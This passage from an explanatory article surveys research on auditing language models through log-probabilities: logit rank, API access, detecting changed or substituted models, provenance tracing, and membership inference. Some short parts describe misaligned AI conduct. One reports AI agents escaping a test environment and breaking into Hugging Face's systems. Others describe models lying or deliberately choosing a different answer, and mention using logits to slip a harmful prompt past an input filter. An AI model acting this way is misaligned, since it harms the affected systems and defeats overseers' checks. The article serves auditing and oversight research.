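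Golowich and colleagues suggest that someone could use this to get a harmful prompt past a filter that inspects inputs. They didn't test that, and their method still had to run the model on the target prompt to find the weights. They expect that a different, perhaps weaker, model could supply the weights instead.

If the rank were exactly *d*, the model's outputs would match those of a much simpler machine that stores *d* numbers and, for each new token, multiplies them by a matrix chosen for that token. The match wouldn't imply that the real model works this way inside, or identify any component responsible for the pattern.

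The same researchers, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), proved in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* that an algorithm can efficiently learn a close approximation of a model with approximately low rank if it can request logits for any text it chooses. Samples of ordinary output are not enough in general, because even a model of rank 2 can encode a problem that researchers widely believe no efficient algorithm can learn from samples. A simplified version of the algorithm, tested on a tiny model that writes children's stories, learned to produce readable but clumsy text, such as "One day was a little girl".

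The proof requires the error to fall quickly as the rank rises, but in OLMo2-1b it fell slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/*d*^0.1, where *d* is now the rank of the approximation. At that rate, halving the error would take a rank about 1,000 times higher. The theorem gives companies a reason to think that logits could make copying easier, but it doesn't yet cover real models.

### Which services return log-probabilities

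Anyone can download an open-weight model and compute all of its logits, so access is mainly a problem for closed models. In 2025 Chauvin and colleagues tested the endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers. An endpoint is one model offered by one provider. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. These included all the available models from xAI, several from OpenAI and many open-weight models. The researchers' examples include no model from Anthropic.

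Access to closed models' log-probabilities has since narrowed. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none", and its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, doesn't offer that setting. Google once promoted log-probabilities in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a guide based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. J_Kvt later asked on Google's developer forum why they had disappeared, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, and was told that this was intended and that "3.X models" no longer return them. A user in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reported that preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had returned log-probabilities until the day they began returning an error.

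| Company | Models | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| Google | Gemini 3.X | No |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, according to J_Kvt |
| xAI | Models on OpenRouter in 2025 | The 8 likeliest tokens |
| Various hosts | Some open-weight models on OpenRouter in 2025 | The 5 to 20 likeliest tokens |

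Even services that offer log-probabilities can fail to return them. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers tested several OpenAI models with reasoning switched off. They could get the log-probability of the token the model had chosen, but asking for two or more of the most likely tokens often caused a server error. Some uses also need the loss on text the user supplies. OpenAI limited access to this loss in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining log-probabilities with "echo", a setting that repeats the prompt in the output.

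Neither OpenAI's guide nor the reply on Google's forum gives a reason for the restrictions. Even without them, log-probabilities would be harder to interpret for reasoning models. These models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so the log-probability of an answer depends on the chain that came before it. The answer's overall probability is an average over all the chains the model could have written, so a tester would still have to sample many of them to estimate it.

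### Should auditors have them?

If a company returns log-probabilities to every customer, its competitors can use them to estimate the model's width and to train a cheaper model that imitates it. It is less clear how much this adds to the existing risk of selling access to the model, because competitors can also train on its ordinary replies. Carlini and colleagues left open whether attacks like theirs are a greater threat than that kind of imitation.

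These risks are much easier to control with an auditor than with an anonymous customer. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically, and work at the company's offices. They acknowledge that an auditor with several clients could still accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. Providing complete logits should also require little extra computation, since the model already calculates them for every token.

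The case for giving auditors more than text goes back to a 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues, which argued that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Charnock and colleagues, with Casper as a co-author, cite it for the finding that black-box methods are unreliable at detecting backdoors (behaviours that a secret trigger sets off) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Log-probabilities alone wouldn't solve either problem, because they reduce the number of samples an auditor needs but the auditor still has to try the right prompt.

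Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what different kinds of access add to an audit. They trained small neural networks to carry out three simulated audits and varied how much information each network received.

In the first audit, the network estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Access to logits and hidden layers reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, since the gap depends only on the predictions. In the second, it tried to detect when a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. With only yes-or-no predictions, the AUC was about 0.50. Adding the logit raised it by 0.08 on average, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. Both audits used small classifiers with five inputs, so the numbers may be quite different for language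 models.

The third audit tested how well networks could detect lies told by four open language models. Without access to the models' hidden layers, networks trained on 3,000 replies reached an average AUC of 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, they reached 0.92 with 100 replies and 0.98 with 3,000. But the networks were trained on replies from models that had been told to deceive. On other kinds of lies, the average AUC with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one of these kinds, in which a model deliberately picks a different answer from its usual one, networks that saw log-probabilities but no hidden layers did best.

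This audit probably understates the value of log-probabilities, because the networks received only eight numbers summarising them for each reply. The rank argument shows that complete logits, collected over enough prompts, determine the final hidden vector up to a linear transformation. An auditor with complete logits would therefore have much of the information in the layer nearest the output, where Goyal and colleagues found most of the benefit for detecting lies.

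The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, without specifying the level. This can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, which Charnock and colleagues match to black-, grey- and white-box access. They suggest grey-box access, which includes log-probabilities, for models with a significant jump in capabilities, and they think black-box access could be enough for a minor update.

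Outsiders have sometimes had less access than that. Goyal and colleagues describe a case in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't run a single prompt on the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

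The break-in did not have to be reported either. Goyal and colleagues point out that California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models, requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. Some proposed US federal legislation would require audits of the companies that build such models, but how much access auditors should get remains unresolved.

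## Can outsiders detect that a model has been changed or copied?

The results of a safety evaluation may no longer apply if the company later fine-tunes the model, compresses it to save money or puts a different one behind the same name, and customers usually can't tell when this happens. Chauvin and colleagues point out that regulators have the same problem when they assess a service once and assume it won't change. Three times in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered instructions. Two of those incidents were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Changes can also be accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude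 Sonnet 4.

### Tracking log-probabilities over time

Log-probability tracking, which Chauvin and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, is a very cheap way to detect that a model has changed. The tester sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output and the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Fine-tuning or compressing a model typically alters all of its weights, so these log-probabilities should change at least slightly, even though "x" is unrelated to the purpose of the change.

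Log-probabilities also vary when nobody has changed the model. Providers process many customers' requests in batches, and the batch affects how the computers round intermediate results. Successive requests may also go to different chips. The tester therefore has to repeat the request and compare averages.

Suppose the tester collects ten responses in one week and ten in the next. For every token that appears in any response, the tester averages its log-probability over each week. (If a token is missing from one response, the tester fills in the lowest value in that response, since the true value can't be higher.) The test statistic *S* is the average absolute difference between the two weeks. With three tokens, it might look like this:

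| Token | Mean, week 1 | Mean, week 2 | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.50 | −0.53 | 0.03 |
| B | −1.20 | −1.10 | 0.10 |
| C | −2.40 | −2.45 | 0.05 |

Here *S* is 0.06. To find out whether that is a lot, the tester runs a permutation test, which pools all twenty responses, deals them at random into two groups of ten, and recomputes *S*. If the model hasn't changed, the weeks are just arbitrary labels, and the real *S* should look like the ones from random deals. If only 3 of 1,000 random deals give an *S* of 0.06 or more, the p-value is 0.003. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if nothing had changed.)

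To measure how well this works, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five open models. They fine-tuned some on 1 to 512 real conversations, removed weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. They compared tracking against two other methods, a test of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and model equality testing, which compares samples of text.

| Test | AUC | Tokens per comparison (input, output) | Cost per year of hourly sampling |
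|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 28, 20 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 210,000, 9,900 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 29,000, 20,000 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the clearer advantage is the price. The $0.14 pays for one request per hour. At that rate, collecting ten responses after a change takes about ten hours.

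Tracking was also much more sensitive to small changes, and could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It reached an AUC of 0.9 with only about 0.1% of the weights removed. To reach the same AUC, the algebra questions needed about 6% removed, and model equality testing needed half. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. In the smallest model, one step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

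This could help detect models with secret triggers, which behavioural tests may never happen to include. Fine-tuning a model to respond to a trigger would probably also shift its response to "x", so a tester with earlier readings might detect the tampering without knowing the trigger. This is a guess, because none of the 290 versions contained a planted trigger.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They couldn't know when real changes had happened, so they flagged a suspected change only when *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes,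 xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details. Nebius did say that it makes changes regularly.

An alarm shows that something changed, but not what changed or whether it matters. The cause could be new hardware, a software update or a model that no longer refuses dangerous requests. On one endpoint run by the provider Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which probably means someone made a superficial change to the tokenizer. The sensible response to an alarm is to rerun the safety evaluation.

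### Tests that need only text

Many services don't return log-probabilities, as the previous section described. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, showed how to compare two sources using only their replies. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted source, such as the published weights or the same service at an earlier date. For each pair of replies to a prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token, and then computes:

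distance = average matches within the service's replies + average matches within the trusted replies − 2 × average matches between the two groups

Suppose replies from the same source match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and replies from different sources match at 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. For identical models, it should be close to zero. The tester can again get a p-value by shuffling the replies between the groups.

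With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test detected a median of 77.4% of models that the researchers had compressed or watermarked, at a false-positive rate of 5%. Most of these changes were much larger than the subtlest ones in Chauvin and colleagues' benchmark, which helps to explain the low AUC there. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints offering Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 each. Eleven differed from Meta's released weights, some by more than an entirely different model would have.

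The rank-based uniformity test needs only one reply per prompt from the service, but the tester must have a genuine copy of the model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send 100 ordinary user prompts to the service and generate 100 replies to each prompt with their own copy. They score every reply by finding each token's rank in the copy's list of most likely next tokens and averaging the logarithms of those ranks.

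If the service runs the same model as the tester's copy, its reply is equally likely to rank 1st, 50th or 100th among the copy's replies. Over 100 prompts, the ranks should therefore be spread evenly. If too many fall at one end or in the middle, the service is running something else. The provider returns only text, so the test takes the detailed probabilities from the tester's copy.

This scoring also avoids some false alarms. Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted the text by one character and caused model equality testing to flag the service in every trial. After Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the test flagged the service in only about a fifth of trials.

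Border inputs, the subject of Chauvin and Lalanne's paper, are prompts after which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. Suppose their logits differ by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the model picks them about 50.25% and 49.75% of the time, and distinguishing this from a tie would take more than 100,000 samples. At a temperature of 0.001, dividing the logits by the temperature increases the gap to 10, and the model picks the more likely token 99.995% of the time. If a small change to the weights created this gap between two tied tokens, a tester sampling at the lower temperature would see a mixture of both before the change and almost always the same one afterwards.

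Exact ties occur because rounding often gives nearby logits the same value. To find border inputs, the tester sends random short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched.

On an extended version of the earlier benchmark, sampling five border inputs three times each reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. Model equality testing reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 for $67. Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 live endpoints for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which the provider redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

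The method fails if the tester can't see the first token the model writes. This happened with two models whose provider hid their reasoning, and it is likely to affect other reasoning models too.

### When a provider tries to hide a substitution

None of these tests work if a provider recognises a tester's requests and sends them to the genuine model, because the replies then don't show what other customers get. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses this tactic and three others: using a compressed version of the model, randomly mixing replies from two models, and returning less information.

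| Test | What the tester needs | How a provider could escape detection |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities and earlier readings | Withhold log-probabilities, recognise the prompt or replay stored answers |
| Model equality testing | Several replies per prompt and a trusted source of replies | Notice the repeated prompts and reroute them |
| Rank-based uniformity test | One reply per prompt and a copy of the model | Substitute a very similar model or divert only a few requests |
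| Border inputs | Short prompts at the lowest temperature and earlier readings | Recognise the unusual prompts or hide the first token |

A tester can make some evasion harder by using longer prompts instead of always sending "x", since log-probability tracking works about equally well with them. Chauvin and colleagues also argue that a provider who faked consistent answers would risk creating inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught faking would hurt the provider more than an undisclosed update would. But a provider can obstruct the test without lying. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for requests to its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, which makes one-token monitoring more expensive.

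Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that a provider diverts to a substitute model from none to all, and averaged their test's detection rate over that range. When the substitute was the same model with a hidden prompt that switched off its safeguards, the average was between 0.86 and 0.90. For versions compressed to 4 bits per weight, it was between 0.39 and 0.64. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, it was about 0.05, which is what false alarms alone would produce. With the same number of requests, model equality testing did worse on the hidden prompts and the 4-bit versions, and performed at or near chance on these 8-bit versions. Zhu and colleagues did not try their test against a provider who knows exactly how it works and diverts only the prompts least likely to reveal the substitution.

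A pass is therefore weak evidence that a service is honest. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used model equality testing to audit "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It found that one service's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from OpenAI's, but it warns against treating a pass as certification that a service supplies the model it claims to. Cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a reply would be stronger evidence. According to Chauvin and colleagues, one such scheme takes several minutes per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model, and a much faster alternative still needs the provider's cooperation.

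### Tracing a model to its training run

Someone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it and release the result under a new name. If the original has a dangerous flaw, the copy may have it too, so it helps to know where a model came from. The change tests above aren't suitable for tracing a model's origin, because they are meant to flag a fine-tuned copy as different from the original.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, rely on language models' tendency to give slightly higher probabilities to texts from late in their training. A model's derivatives inherit this pattern, and fine-tuning rarely removes it. The title likens the models to palimpsests, parchments that someone scraped clean and wrote on again, often leaving traces of the older text.

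To run the test, the original developer takes a random sample of training texts and notes when each appeared in training. The developer then computes each text's log-probability under the suspect model and subtracts its log-probability under an unrelated reference model. Finally, the developer measures the Spearman correlation between these differences and the training order. This correlation compares two rankings, and is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

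Suppose four texts, listed in training order, have differences of 0.01, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.05. Only the middle two are out of order, which gives a correlation of 0.8. Four of the 24 possible orders give a correlation of at least 0.8, so the p-value is 4/24, or about 0.17. This result would be unremarkable for an unrelated model.

This p-value is exact because the developer shuffled the data at random before training. A model with no connection to that training run can't depend on how the shuffle came out, so for such a model all 24 orders are equally likely. This is true whatever the texts contain and however the suspect was built. Even a model that someone else trained on the same texts would show no correlation if they shuffled the texts separately.

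The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but the developer can use many texts. With 100,000 texts, a correlation of 0.02 would have a p-value of about 10^-10. A good reference model also helps a lot. In one experiment on a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, 20 million tokens gave a p-value of 0.21 without a reference model and 8 × 10^-20 with a closely matched one.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 fine-tuned versions of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. In their summary, they report p-values of at most about 10^-8 in all but six cases, but their detailed results contain seven exceptions, four from Pythia and three from OLMo. The OLMo exceptions still had p-values below 10^-4. For three of the Pythia exceptions, fine-tuning had raised the loss on pretraining text from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6, increasing perplexity from about 20 to at least 90. They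 conclude that these models go undetected only because fine-tuning made them much worse. That may not deter someone who copies a model for one narrow task and doesn't care how well it predicts general web text.

The test also revealed that pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use, is probably mislabelled. According to its documentation, it was trained on a version of the data with duplicates removed. But its losses showed no correlation with the order of that version, and they clearly correlated with the order of the original data (p ≈ 10^-60).

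If the provider returns only text, the developer can give the suspect model the start of each training text and check whether the model's next token matches the text's. One sample for each of three million texts was enough for a p-value of 1.6 × 10^-4 on OLMo. A larger test, with eight million short texts and seven queries for each, would cost an estimated $180 at GPT-4.1 mini's prices.

Detection is harder when the developer has only published text and can't query the model that wrote it. One method counts phrases that the text shares with different parts of the training data, but it needed several hundred thousand tokens to give a consistent result. Another method needs less text. It repeats the last part of the training with the data in a new order, then checks whether the original model gives the text a higher probability than the retrained models do. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter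 OLMo model, the median p-value was 0.0014, but the results varied widely between trials.

The biggest practical obstacle is that outsiders need the training data in the order the model saw it, which few companies publish. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a company could disclose the order of only some documents, such as those from Wikipedia, so a third party could check the result.

### Copies and lookalikes

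Other provenance tests measure how similarly two models behave, which doesn't require training data. But models can be similar without one being a copy of the other. Kuditipudi and colleagues demonstrated this with a test by Nikolic and colleagues that counts how often two models produce the same tokens. Two Pythia models trained separately on almost the same data had a similarity of 0.798, higher than the 0.771 between one of them and its own fine-tuned derivative. The test would have classified the two separately trained models as related, with a p-value of about 10^-5.

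*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tries to reduce this problem by choosing its questions carefully. As in an exam, shared unusual mistakes are much better evidence of copying than shared correct answers. *Stemma* therefore looks for multiple-choice questions that the original model confidently gets wrong whatever the order of the options, and on which an unrelated model rarely makes the same mistake. It selects 40 of these from a pool of 3,000, asks the suspect model each one with the options in four different orders, and calculates how often the suspect gives the original model's answer.

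On 770 pairs of models, Stemma had an AUC of 0.967 and identified 87.8% of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. Four older methods had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.67, but part of the gap came from differences in the models' prompt formats. With plain prompts throughout, Nikolic and colleagues' test had an AUC of 0.988 and Stemma had 0.965, though Stemma still identified more related pairs at the 1% false-positive rate.

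The benchmark tested Stemma on some unrelated Qwen models with similar designs and training methods. But Stemma's false-positive rate comes from the pairs in that benchmark, and could be higher for models that share almost all their training data and may have learned the same mistakes from it. The palimpsest test doesn't have this problem, because its p-value depends only on the shuffle.

Even with a 1% false-positive rate, about half of the models that Stemma flagged would be false positives if only one suspect model in 100 were a real derivative. Zhang and colleagues assume that the copier hasn't tried to evade the test, for example by retraining the model on the public question set that the probes come from. They advise against accusing anyone of copying based on a Stemma score alone, and recommend checking the score against licences, development records and other technical evidence.

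## Can losses show whether a text was in the training data?

Membership inference tests whether a known model trained on a particular text, while the palimpsest test uses a known training run to look for models that came from it.

Knowing whether a text was in the training data matters for safety. If a model trained on the questions in a safety test, its score may reflect memory more than ability or good behaviour. If a developer says it left out hazardous material, such as papers on making viruses more contagious, outsiders who can't inspect the data may want another way to check. But tests for whether a text was in the data can also threaten privacy. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez et al., 2026) gives the example of a medical study, where learning that someone's record was in the data can reveal that the person has the disease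 being studied. For this reason, papers usually call the tests "attacks", even when an auditor runs them.

### How to score a text

Suppose a text has *T* tokens, with losses ℓ₁ to ℓ_T and an average loss of *L*. Most tests use a variation on one of these scores:

| Score | Formula | Points to membership if |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | *L* = (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_T) / *T* | Low |
| Zlib ratio | (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_T) / size of the compressed text | Low |
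| Min-K% | Average of the highest *K*% of the token losses | Low |
| Reference ratio | *L* in the reference model − *L* in the tested model | High |
| LiRA | Probability density of *L* for models trained with the text / density for models trained without it | High |

A text can have a low loss because it was in the training data, but it may also just be easy to predict. The zlib ratio adjusts for this by dividing the text's total loss by its size after compression with zlib, an ordinary file-compression program that shrinks repetitive text more. Suppose a legal notice and a news report have 100 tokens each. The notice has a total loss of 100 nats and compresses to 120 bytes, while the report has a total loss of 180 nats and compresses to 300 bytes. The notice looks more like training data by plain loss, but the report does by the zlib ratio, which is 0.60 for the report and 0.83 for the notice.

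Min-K% averages the loss over only the *K*% of tokens with the highest loss, on the theory that an unfamiliar text will usually contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probability. If one ten-token text has a loss of 2 on every token, and another has a loss of 1 on eight tokens and 6 on the other two, both have an average loss of 2. With *K* = 20, their scores are 2 and 6, so the first looks more like training data.

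A newer method compares each token's loss with how uncertain the model was at that point. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a multiple of the entropy from the loss. The entropy is the average loss the model would have if the next token were drawn from its own probabilities. A low loss is then stronger evidence that the text was in the training data where the model had many plausible options.

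The reference ratio is a difference between two losses. It is called a ratio because subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing probabilities. LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, uses many reference models instead of one. The attacker trains them on random subsets of a dataset, so that only some of them are trained on the text, then fits one bell curve to the scores from those models and another to the scores from the rest.

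For example, suppose the loss on a text averages 2.90 in models that trained on it and 3.00 in models that didn't, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. If the tested model's loss is 2.90, the ratio of the two densities is *e*², or about 7.4 in favour of membership. If its loss is 2.95, the ratio is 1 and the test is uninformative. An "offline" version takes less compute because it trains only models without the text, then measures how unusual the tested model's loss would be among them. A loss of 2.90 is two standard deviations below their average, and a loss that low or lower would occur about 2% of the time.

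### Why early results looked better than they were

To measure how well a score works, researchers need texts they know were in the training data (members) and texts they know were not (non-members). Most companies keep their training data secret, so many researchers used dates to separate the two groups. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after 2023.

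Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how to tell these two groups apart without a language model. They guessed that a text was a member if the latest date it mentioned was before 2023. At a false-positive rate of 5%, this identified 52.3% of members, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. A simple classifier that counted words identified 94.7%. On all eight benchmarks they checked, methods like these beat the best reported attack without using the model.

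Narrowing the gap between dates doesn't fully solve the problem. One benchmark compared arXiv papers from February and March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", a term connected with the ICCV conference, whose submission deadline fell that month.

In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether the attacks were detecting dates. They replaced WikiMIA's members with older Wikipedia text that the developers of the Pythia models had held out of training. Min-K% still had an AUC of about 0.7, although neither group was in the training data. When they compared real members with held-out text from the same Wikipedia collection, the AUC was close to 0.5.

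Researchers still use benchmarks with this flaw. Ke and colleagues report improvements on WikiMIA. In *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, Yi and Li (2026) estimate membership by repeatedly sampling the next word, so they can test models that hide their log-probabilities. But their benchmark for commercial models compares events from 2015 and 2016 with events from 2025, so good results could again come from the difference in dates.

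*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a more careful benchmark, built from the open training data of OLMo 2. The researchers matched members and non-members on vocabulary, and on date and text quality where possible, until a word-counting classifier did no better than chance at telling them apart. The best of 18 attacks had an average AUC of 0.68. Among the attacks that needed no labelled examples, the best was the zlib ratio, one of the simplest. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other data. When the researchers mismatched the two groups, some AUCs changed by up to 0.42.

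### How well the strongest attack works

Weak results could mean that training leaves little trace, or that these scores are bad at detecting it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tried to find out which in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), by running LiRA at a scale few attackers could match. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, and used 128 of them for each attack. Because they chose every training set at random from a larger collection, members and non-members didn't differ systematically.

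When the models trained once on each text, with a standard amount of data for their size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 improved the result by only 0.2%. Repeating the training data helped more, raising the AUC for a model with 140 million weights from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

The verdicts on individual texts were also unstable. For many texts, the chance of a correct verdict was close to 50%, so retraining with a different random seed could easily change the verdict. Jebreel and colleagues found the same problem in image classifiers and models of shopping data. The examples that LiRA flagged most confidently differed a lot from run to run.

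Hayes and colleagues found that 713 of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores were in the training data. Even for the one that was easiest to extract, someone would have needed about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting the model to reproduce the next 50 tokens. So a model's failure to reproduce a text doesn't rule out that the text was in its training data.

### The OLMo 2 experiment

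The best evidence using real documents and an official training recipe comes from Banaei and colleagues, who used coin flips to decide which documents to include in the training data. The Allen Institute for AI had trained OLMo 2 1B on 4 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a stage called mid-training. Banaei and colleagues reran mid-training from the institute's saved checkpoint.

First they put together 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts. The documents in each pair came from the same kind of source and had similar lengths and similar losses before mid-training. They randomly chose one document from each pair to replace some of the official training data and left the other out. The replacements took up only about 0.2% of the positions in the data. The institute's own model had started from the same weights and trained on the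 same data in the same order at all the other positions, so it was an almost perfect reference.

Loss on the inserted arXiv papers was about 0.065 nats per token lower in the rerun than in the official model. But loss on the held-out papers paired with them was also 0.042 lower, because the rerun had trained on thousands of other arXiv papers. The remaining 0.023 came from training on the inserted papers themselves. Comparing the two models without the held-out papers would have overestimated this effect almost threefold.

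The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once. On average, training on a document lowered its loss by 0.0221 nats per token relative to its partner, and the effect was in the expected direction in 85.4% of pairs. An effect of this size is weak evidence about any one document, because losses on documents the model never trained on changed by similar amounts, with a standard deviation of 0.029.

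| Reference model | AUC | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Official run with the same data order | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| Official run with a different data order | 0.745 | 3.7% |
| Checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% |
| None (Min-K%) | 0.527 | 1.3% |
| None (plain loss) | 0.519 | 1.4% |

No real attacker would have the first reference. The second is nearly as good, so an attacker doesn't need to know the data order, but does need the same mixture of data and enough computing power to train on it. Without a reference, the best score was the loss minus the entropy, which is close to Ke and colleagues' method. Its AUC was only 0.566. The zlib ratio, which did best in Shi and colleagues' benchmark, reached 0.517. Shi and colleagues hadn't matched their documents on difficulty, which may explain part of the gap.

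With a separate threshold for each type of document, the test detected 52% of Stack Exchange posts but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. The average effect was about the same for both, but it varied much more among papers than among posts. With a single threshold for all documents, adjusting each document's score for the noise in its token losses raised the detection rate from 3.8% to 8.8%.

Repetition strengthened the effect here too, almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32. The test caught 6% of arXiv papers that appeared once, 14% of those that appeared twice, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times. The figures for repeated papers are rough, because there were only about 100 pairs at each number of copies.

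Models also forget documents as training continues. Documents inserted early in mid-training kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end, compared with 82% for those inserted last. This forgetting was not visible in the final model, because training changes the weights more early in the stage, so the early documents had started from a much higher peak.

Finally, the researchers put both models through the official post-training, which turns a text predictor into a chatbot. About 89% of the average effect remained, although the AUC fell to 0.697 and the effect shifted between documents. A developer therefore can't rely on post-training to remove the evidence.

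All these results come from one fairly small model and one stage of its training. The researchers chose the reference ratio in advance but added several of the other analyses later, including those on forgetting and post-training.

### What a flagged document means

Suppose an investigator uses the best reference from this experiment to screen 10,000 documents, of which 1% were in the training data. The test flags about 4 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members, so a flagged document has about a 4% chance of being a member. If half of the documents were in the training data, the test would flag 190 members and 50 non-members, and the chance would rise to 79%.

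| Share of candidates that are members | Chance that a flagged document is a member |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 50% | 79% |

The investigator usually doesn't know which row applies. A positive result can be useful evidence when there is already good reason to suspect a document, but searching a large archive for leaked records would mostly turn up false positives.

### Testing a whole collection

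The same weak evidence becomes strong when an investigator can combine many documents. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the difference within a pair had a mean of 0.0221 and a standard deviation of 0.0309, so the mean was 0.715 standard deviations above zero. Averaging *n* pairs leaves the mean unchanged but divides the standard deviation by the square root of *n*. For a false-positive rate of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (a "power" of 80%), the standard formula gives:

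*n* = ((1.645 + 0.842) / 0.715)² ≈ 12.1

So 13 matched pairs are enough. With the checkpoint from before mid-training as the reference, it takes 87.

These numbers depend on having non-members that are similar to the texts being tested. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers with Stack Exchange posts, none of which had been inserted into the training data, and the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Adding more documents would increase the statistical confidence of this wrong result.

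In dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues propose, the investigator tries to get comparable non-members from the writer of the suspect text. A novelist might supply published chapters as the suspect set and unpublished drafts as the comparison set. The investigator splits both sets in two and computes many membership scores on the first halves. A simple linear model then learns which scores separate published from unpublished text. The investigator applies this model to the second halves and tests whether its outputs for the two sets differ statistically.

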